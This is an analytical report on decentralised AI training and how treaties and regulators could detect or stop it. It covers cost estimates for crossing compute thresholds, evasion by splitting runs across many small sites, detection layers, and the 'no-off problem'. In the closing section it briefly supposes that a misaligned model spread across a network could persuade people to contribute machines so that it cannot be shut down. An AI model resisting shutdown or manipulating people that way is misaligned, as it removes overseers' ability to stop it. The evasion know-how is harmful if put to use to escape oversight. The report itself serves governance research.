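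- η_H covers infrequent synchronisation. If replicas train alone for H steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, the factor is 1 − α log₁₀(H), and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps alone cost about 8.5 per cent.
- η_comp covers compression of the messages. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep covers divergence between replicas that have learned from different data. Two replicas may each find a good solution, while the average of the two is worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and causes most of the loss in most of the runs.
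- η_act covers splitting one model across several nodes, which then have to compress the activations they exchange. It is 1 if every node holds a full replica.

For example, if the factors were 0.915, 0.99, 0.5 and 1, η would be 0.45, and 10^25 operations across scattered hardware would be equivalent to 4.5 × 10^24 in one data centre.

The correction for model size comes last. Because a node's memory limits the size of a replica, a developer with plenty of compute may train a small model on too much text, when a larger model trained on less would turn out better. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments measured the best balance between weights and tokens, and Rahman uses them to calculate a second factor, χ:

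C_quality = C_local × χ

C_quality is quality-adjusted compute, the amount of well-balanced central training that would produce an equally good model.

### The price of each threshold

The next table gives the cheapest run that Rahman found for several targets. Dividing each target by η gives the operations performed.

| Target (central-equivalent FLOP) | Hardware cost | Operations performed | η | χ | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
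|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the limit in MIRI's treaty | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25, as for GPT-4 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26, California's threshold | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

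The first run slightly exceeds its target, with a C_local of 1.3 × 10^24. The costs cover chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff. Rahman estimates that scattered training at 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as central training.

The $3.8 billion run exceeds California's legal threshold, but its model would be only about as good as one trained centrally in a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly the compute used for GPT-4, 1/3 of Rahman's figure for GPT-5 and 1/24 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the result as frontier-level models above every existing or proposed threshold. Rahman's figures support the claim about thresholds, but not the claim that the models would be frontier-level.

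Spending more also brings diminishing returns. Raising the cost almost ninefold, from $441 million to $3.8 billion, multiplies the quality-adjusted compute by only 1.75. The last two runs perform about the same number of operations, but the more expensive one splits its model between nodes and synchronises more often, which keeps the replicas closer together. Its chips evidently spend far more time waiting for data.

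Crossing a legal threshold costs less than the headline figures. Rahman's targets are in central-equivalent compute, but the legal thresholds are set in operations performed, with no allowance for waste. The $31 million run performs 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so at the same cost per operation, about $11 million of hardware would be enough to pass the EU's threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 falls between the third and fourth rows, which cost $91 million and $441 million. The resulting model would only match one trained well in a central facility with about 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore break California's reporting rules for far less than $3.8 billion, but with a correspondingly weaker model.

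### How far the estimate reaches beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas. The estimates apply those factors to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many replicas. The $1.6 million estimate is the most reliable because a run that small needs very few replicas. The $31 million estimate assumes moderately more replicas than were tested, and the $3.8 billion estimate assumes so many more that it is only a rough guide to the cost. Rahman also warns of substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

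Much of the evidence on divergence comes from Charles and colleagues' *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with data parallelism for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. Rahman assumes that this improvement continues in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. With four replicas, the difference shrank from 2.0 per cent at the smallest size to about 0.2 per cent at 4 billion weights, then rose to 0.3 per cent at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for their two largest models instead of tuning them, which may explain the rise.

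Covenant-72B partly tested the simulator after Rahman had built its first version. The run compressed its messages 146-fold, whereas Rahman had assumed 16-fold. Rahman also counts its match with LLaMA-2-70B as confirmation, although Covenant-72B did worse than that model on several tests of everyday reasoning. The run supports extrapolating to larger models but provides little evidence about using more replicas, because it combined only about 17 contributions per round.

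Recent work suggests that the penalty for many replicas may be too high. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares methods with 8 to 128 replicas and the same total compute. With eight replicas, a different way of merging them lowered the loss by more than 2 per cent compared with DiLoCo. By the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, that is worth about

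(1 ÷ 0.98)^(2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ 1.5

times the compute, enough to cancel Epoch AI's whole penalty for eight nodes. Some of the gain might also be available to central runs, which would leave part of the gap in place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which matched data parallelism with eight learners, also reports no harm to the model's later fine-tuning.

The estimates for models split across nodes could be wrong in the other direction. Rahman calculates that η_act would fall to 0.56 with eight pipeline stages and cautious assumptions about compression. In a network of 2,000 nodes, this would put quality-adjusted compute 49 per cent below the best guess.

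### Assumptions that help or hinder the developer

Several of Rahman's assumptions make scattered training look harder than it might be. The simulated developer uses only published methods, and its links are slow. At one gigabit per second, the cost of 10^25 FLOP falls from $31 million to $13 million, though at 10 megabits per second it rises to $2.8 billion. The correction for model size also penalises every model trained on more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, although developers often choose to do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. That objection applies to modest excesses, but the $3.8 billion run would use 51 times the recommended amount of text, which no developer would choose if it could train a larger model.

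Other assumptions are generous to the developer, and the most doubtful concerns data. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good text and puts the need at the upper end at tens of trillions of tokens. The figures for the $3.8 billion run imply much more. Its model has 180 billion weights, so the 6ND formula gives

(2.5 × 10^26) ÷ (6 × 180 × 10^9) ≈ 235 trillion tokens,

almost 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The developer would have to repeat its text many times or generate new text, and repeated text teaches a model less. The run's true quality-adjusted compute is therefore probably below 2.1 × 10^25. For the $31 million run, the same calculation gives about 28 trillion tokens, which is much more plausible.

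The time limit matters even more for the cost. Rahman takes it from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth of chip performance per dollar, training efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips, better methods and more money. Rahman assumes that a treaty has slowed them to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year:

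T = 1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2.0 years.

At today's rates, with chips improving 1.37-fold a year, efficiency tripling and spending growing 3.5-fold, the limit is about four and a half months. A run that short would need more than five times as much hardware to perform the same number of operations. The cost would rise from $31 million to at least $165 million, and probably more because adding replicas increases losses.

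Rahman argues that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. The table does not support this for runs sized to just reach their targets. In six months, the hardware for the $31 million run would perform a quarter of the run's operations, about 6.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. The developer could compensate by buying more hardware, but that would change the price.

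Finally, Rahman assumes that every node finishes on time. This is the least worrying of the generous assumptions, because SWARM and Google DeepMind's learners already have ways to handle slow or failed machines.

### Money and hardware as limits

Epoch AI agrees that slow links are not the main obstacle. It considers gathering enough hardware the harder problem, and thinks projects that train over the internet are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade. It also expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres.

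Epoch AI's assessment concerns networks that recruit volunteers or investors, while Rahman's concerns a developer that buys its own hardware and accepts the waste to escape regulation. For such a developer, $31 million is not much of a barrier, since many start-ups raise more. Only a few companies and governments could spend $3.8 billion, and even that buys a model well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's view is therefore persuasive for frontier runs but offers little reassurance about runs near the EU's threshold. MIRI calls the costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with a reason to pay them.

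Better training methods could quickly change what those sums buy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. Suppose it falls threefold and scattered runs benefit fully. A year later, a model as good as that of the $3.8 billion run would need

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 7.0 × 10^24

quality-adjusted FLOP. In Rahman's table, that amount lies between the runs costing $31 million and $91 million. The price would fall so sharply because the smaller run would avoid most of the losses that make the largest one so expensive.

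### MIRI's limit on memory

Rahman's results led MIRI to change its proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, had originally defined a covered cluster by computing capacity alone. Owners would have to keep any cluster above the 16-H100 limit in a monitored facility. A group of chips counts as one cluster if the chips meet any of three conditions:

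- They are in the same place.
- More than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their servers.
- They are networked to work on a job together.

The last condition already covers a scattered run, no matter how slow its links are. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, a ban may not be enforceable. An inspector who found one small node might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network.

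Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as a compromise. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs would begin, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training would be banned. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the earlier definition a node could stay within the computing limit and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, enough for a much larger replica. The revised definition covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman calculates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered node could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer must then either train a smaller model on too much text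 or split a larger one across nodes, both of which waste compute.

MIRI's accounts of the effect differ. In the paper, Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 per cent, from $31 million to about $46 million. In a blog post published a month earlier, MIRI estimated that the cost of frontier-scale models would nearly double. The paper's figure is more useful because it is for a specific amount of compute. In both accounts, the developer would need about five times as many nodes. The cost rises much less than the number of nodes because each node would contain fewer chips.

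The cheapest runs in Rahman's table for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use nodes with no more than 1,280 gigabytes, so the limit would not change their estimated costs. It would affect the three targets in between, including the EU's threshold.

The paper is also inconsistent about who would have to register. Rahman first recommends covering clusters above 1,280 gigabytes, then writes that only those with at least 4,000 gigabytes, usually 17 or more AI chips, would need to register. But seventeen H100s have only 1,360 gigabytes. The 4,000 figure probably comes from an example of a high-memory node earlier in the same passage. The figure to use is 1,280, which appears in both the treaty and the blog post. The treaty's article on moving chips into monitored facilities also needs updating, because it still describes the rule in terms of computing capacity alone.

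Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users because a standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is true of the H100 generation. A newer Blackwell chip has about 192 gigabytes and is as fast as 2.3 H100s, so an eight-chip server exceeds both limits, with about 1,540 gigabytes and the capacity of 18 H100s. Every participant in Covenant-72B would therefore have had to register its hardware, as would any university laboratory with one such server.

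Barnett thinks the memory limit might be enough to prevent dangerous scattered training. If it isn't, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, though this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Scher and colleagues suggest eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, but expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

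## Evidence from outside the devices

An organiser who hides small clusters will not file reports on them, so a regulator would have to look for evidence that doesn't come from the chips. Splitting a run weakens some of that evidence, because each site uses less electricity and looks more ordinary. But the organiser also has to buy more hardware and involve more people.

### Power use and satellite images

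An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The 2,900 needed for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would therefore draw 3.6 megawatts at a single site. If the organiser spread them over 180 sites, each site would have 16 and draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman concludes that regulators can track frontier data centres through the power grid and satellite images, but that neither heat nor electricity use would reveal nodes below the registration limit. Even the single 3.6-megawatt site for a run near the EU's threshold would be hard to pick out, since Colossus 2 draws almost 350 times as much power.

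Frontier runs would stay visible for longer. If a company divided a gigawatt of chips among ten campuses, each would still draw 100 megawatts and show up on satellite images. The links between the campuses would leave traces too. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion for fibre between its data centres. A run over ordinary internet connections does not require building such links.

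In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. They also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

### Purchases and money

Dividing a training run raises its total cost, roughly threefold at 10^25 FLOP, so investigators would have more purchases to find. Rahman considers financial investigation very well suited to the task and expects purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars by private organisations in market economies to be easy to detect.

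That is persuasive for the $441 million run in Rahman's table, but less so for the $31 million one. The cheaper run has 34 sites, so each would need about $900,000 of equipment, an amount many ordinary companies spend. The organiser could also place the orders through several companies. Rahman notes that money laundering investigators already detect payments split up in this way. They can do this partly because US banks must report large cash transactions and suspicious patterns, and a regulator would need similar reports from chip sellers.

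Financial records have one advantage over device records. If a single organiser pays for everything, an auditor can add up the purchases without knowing what any chip computed. This doesn't work when participants buy their own hardware, because there is no common payer. A government that trains in secret can also hide its spending from banks and auditors.

### Staff who report what they know

Training across scattered hardware requires people to install and repair equipment at every site. Rahman points out that each of them could report the operation, whereas a small team could run a single secure facility. Reporting also requires no new hardware, so it would work for chips already in use.

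The usual model for rewarding informants is a programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. According to Rahman, the programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, protects them from retaliation, and has recovered billions of dollars.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports. The export-control bureau, BIS, would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Fines would pay for the programme. According to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed the Act by unanimous consent on 20 May. Later that month, the Act was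 waiting for action in the House. In June, Representative Thomas Kean's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding it to a larger House bill.

The Act would not reward someone who reported a secret run on lawfully bought chips. Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training. Its rewards would depend on the size of the fines. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum would be $100,000 to $300,000. That is not a large sum for a well-paid engineer who might never work in the industry again. If the organiser could not pay the fine, the informant would get nothing.

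More staff also doesn't necessarily mean more people who know about the training. A technician who installs 16 chips may see only an ordinary server room, while the engineers who manage the training software could be a small group in one office. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

### The chance of exposing at least one site

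Suppose each site has a probability p of exposure in a year, whether through a neighbour, an employee or an electricity company, and that the sites are independent. With n sites operating for t years, the chance that at least one comes to light is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

For 180 sites and a yearly chance of 1 per cent, this gives

1 − 0.99^180 ≈ 84 per cent

over a full year. But 180 nodes of 16 H100s would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and the chance of exposure in that time is only 39 per cent. The next table adds three cases based on Rahman's estimates, in which a run lasts 740 days.

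| Run | Sites | Duration | Exposure at 1% a year per site | Exposure at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in the example above | 180 | 100 days | 39% | 5% |
| Rahman's $31 million run | 34 | 740 days | 50% | 7% |
| The same run with a limit on memory per node | About 170 | 740 days | 97% | 29% |
| Rahman's $3.8 billion run | 4,706 | 740 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The third row shows why Rahman expects a memory limit to make whistleblowing more effective, since each extra node is another place where something can go wrong.

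According to Rahman, a longer run gives investigators more time to find it but needs fewer sites. In this formula the two effects cancel out, so half as many sites working for twice as long have the same chance of exposure.

MIRI is more confident. In an April 2026 post, it assumes tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would talk. The training runs in Rahman's paper, published a month later, need far fewer nodes, even the $3.8 billion run. The argument that someone would talk is therefore strong for the largest runs and fairly weak near the EU's threshold.

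Independence is also doubtful. The same organiser chooses the staff, the buildings and the security rules for every site, so the sites tend to be well hidden together or badly hidden together. Suppose nine organisers in ten are careful, with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent per site, and the tenth is careless, with 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent. But for 180 sites over a year, the chance of exposing at least one is now

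0.9 × 16.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 25 per cent

instead of 84. A government that hides its own run could protect all the sites at once. Shared staff can also work in the investigator's favour, since a contractor who services 50 sites could expose all of them.

### What one site reveals about the others

If investigators had a 1 per cent chance of finding each site in a given year, they would find an average of 1.8 of the 180 sites a year. If those sites did not lead them to others, the organiser would lose about 1 per cent of the hardware. Google DeepMind's learners can already continue training when one of them drops out, which is why Rahman wants inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time rather than one by one.

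An inspector might find messages, contracts or software that point to the rest of the network. MIRI expects this to happen in some cases but acknowledges that an organiser can obscure the connections. Suppose one discovery in four leads to the whole network. Over a year, the chance of uncovering it is then

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.25)^180 ≈ 36 per cent,

less than half the chance of finding a single site.

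Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could respond to ambiguous evidence of this kind by first asking for an explanation, then opening a focused investigation, and then demanding more intrusive checks at that site. The inspecting side could also demand a temporary pause in the computing or impose partial penalties. A pause might be especially informative for a scattered run if inspectors could watch whether other suspected nodes reacted.

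Rahman's precedent for surprise visits is the inspection of US and Russian nuclear facilities under the New START treaty. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, although the paper reports 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. The inspections show that rivals can accept inspectors at short notice in very sensitive places. But the inspectors visited facilities that the two governments had declared and did not have to search for hidden ones. Even with a complete list of addresses, 18 visits a year would cover only a tenth of the 180 sites.

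### Six layers of verification

Since each kind of evidence has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification for agreements between states. Three rely on technology and three on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers whom the other side may not trust |
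| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Someone must make and install the sensors and build trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Too few people may know, or they may stay loyal |
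| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A complete layer would check declared work and search for undeclared work and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think one complete layer could verify an agreement by itself, with the others as backup.

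The backup is valuable because the layers depend on different things. A flaw in a chip's security does not affect a separate sensor, and neither flaw would stop an employee from reporting. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch

1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94 per cent.

Evidence from one layer can also guide the use of another. Interviewers can ask about an odd power reading, and inspectors can install a sensor at an address an informant supplied.

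However, the six layers are not equally useful for finding hidden scattered hardware. Nobody can attach a network tap to an undiscovered site, so the search would probably depend on staff and intelligence agencies until they found the first sites. The layers that rely on these sources need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

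### Measures against companies and against states

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments implemented them. "Burden" means the burden on people not involved in secret training.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
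| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on detection rates. None of the measures is rated highly against a state. A whistleblower programme in one country can hardly protect or reward people inside another country's secret project, while a register at least limits how many chips the project could obtain unnoticed.

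The rating for internet speed limits seems to conflict with Rahman's main text, which calls them likely ineffective. Rahman explains that slower connections would hinder training, but that governments could not realistically keep fast connections from a determined buyer without slowing everyone else's internet. Traffic monitoring has the lowest rating because most traffic is encrypted and the data that nodes exchange can fit within an ordinary household connection.

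The high rating for whistleblowing against private groups seems optimistic for small runs. If each of 34 sites had a 1 per cent chance per year of producing a whistleblower, a two-year run would go unreported about half the time. Rahman doesn't recommend relying on any one measure. A register that accounted for more chips would also give informants and auditors fewer places to watch.

### Open runs and the "no-off" problem

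A regulator could observe an open volunteer run by joining it, without a separate investigation. Stopping the run, or the model it produces, could be much harder.

Alexander Long of Pluralis calls this the "no-off problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model split among a network's members can keep running as long as the remaining machines have room for all the parts and can obtain copies of any that are missing. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on nine graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. In a network of 5,000 such cards, authorities would have to disconnect 4,992 to be sure of stopping the model.

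Payment makes the problem worse. Participants who earn money from the model would lose income by leaving, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. Long also considers the possibility that a model whose aims conflicted with people's could persuade more of them to contribute machines.

In an emergency, a government might be able to stop a training run already under way if the network checks only a sample of contributions and requires a deposit, which anyone caught cheating would lose. The government could join repeatedly, submit bad contributions and accept the losses until the run failed. Long points out that efficient, nearly perfect checks would rule this out, and that physically disrupting communications might then be the only way left to intervene.

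Today's networks are easier to stop. Pluralis could have shut down Pluralis-8B by refusing to issue credentials. Covenant-72B depended on about 20 participants at a time, so a few dozen legal orders might have halted it. An order to the organiser alone might not have been enough, since participants restarted that network after Covenant AI left. Stopping a network would also not recall weights it had already published.

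Long still argues that shared training would lower the overall risk from frontier AI, and *Position Paper* reaches the same conclusion. The case has four parts:

- Companies now race one another and neglect safety. If pooled hardware exceeded what any one company had, they would gain more by cooperating.
- Smaller countries and organisations could own part of a frontier model and have a say in its design, which would spread power more widely.
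- The data and the design would be public, so users could look for dangerous behaviour that someone had built in.
- Nobody could extract the full weights and remove the safeguards alone, because changes would need the network's agreement.

The first argument depends on a scale that no network has reached, since Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The second is reasonable, though Long accepts that members with more hardware would have more influence. Public data and designs would help auditors, but Long goes too far in claiming they would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. A model can develop abilities that nobody planned, and Long's own survey of the technology warns that participants may submit false updates to alter a model's behaviour.

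The argument about safeguards is the strongest, but the property that stops any one member from changing the model also stops any one member from switching it off, which is the no-off problem. The argument also requires weights that nobody can extract, and Pluralis-8B lacked that protection because Pluralis saved the full model. A network could let a few trusted members halt it in an emergency, but participants would then have to accept some of the central control that these networks aim to avoid. Anyone with a copy of the software and the weights could also start again without the emergency halt.
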